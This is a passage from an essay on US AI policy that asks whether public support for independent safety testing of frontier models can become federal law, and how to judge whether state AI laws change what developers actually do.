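Independent safety standards would be a reasonable test of whether public concern can become law, since 86 per cent of Americans support them even if they slow development. The next Congress sits from January 2027 to January 2029. If by the end of that term federal law required independent testing of the most capable models, and an agency had the staff to do it, the democratic process would have turned public support into policy despite a hostile president and well-funded opposition. It would have failed if Congress had only replaced the state laws with a weaker national one.

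A harder test is whether any of these laws changes what a company does. Fines are a poor measure, because a state may issue none either when companies comply or when inspectors miss violations. Better evidence would be state documents showing that a law made a developer postpone a model or add a safeguard it would otherwise have left out. California's law has been in force for only eleven months, and even a perfect record over that time would not show whether it could prevent a catastrophe.

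The 2026 elections cannot show whether voters would reward a politician for preventing a catastrophe. Bores and Lasher both campaigned on AI safety, the towns voted on buildings, and the national result had many other causes. A close race between a candidate who had voted for mandatory testing and one who promised to repeal it would provide better evidence.

There may not be time for many such tests. Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks it more likely than not that AI systems will be building better AI systems by 2028. If he is right, the Congress that convenes in January will probably be the last that can legislate before that happens.
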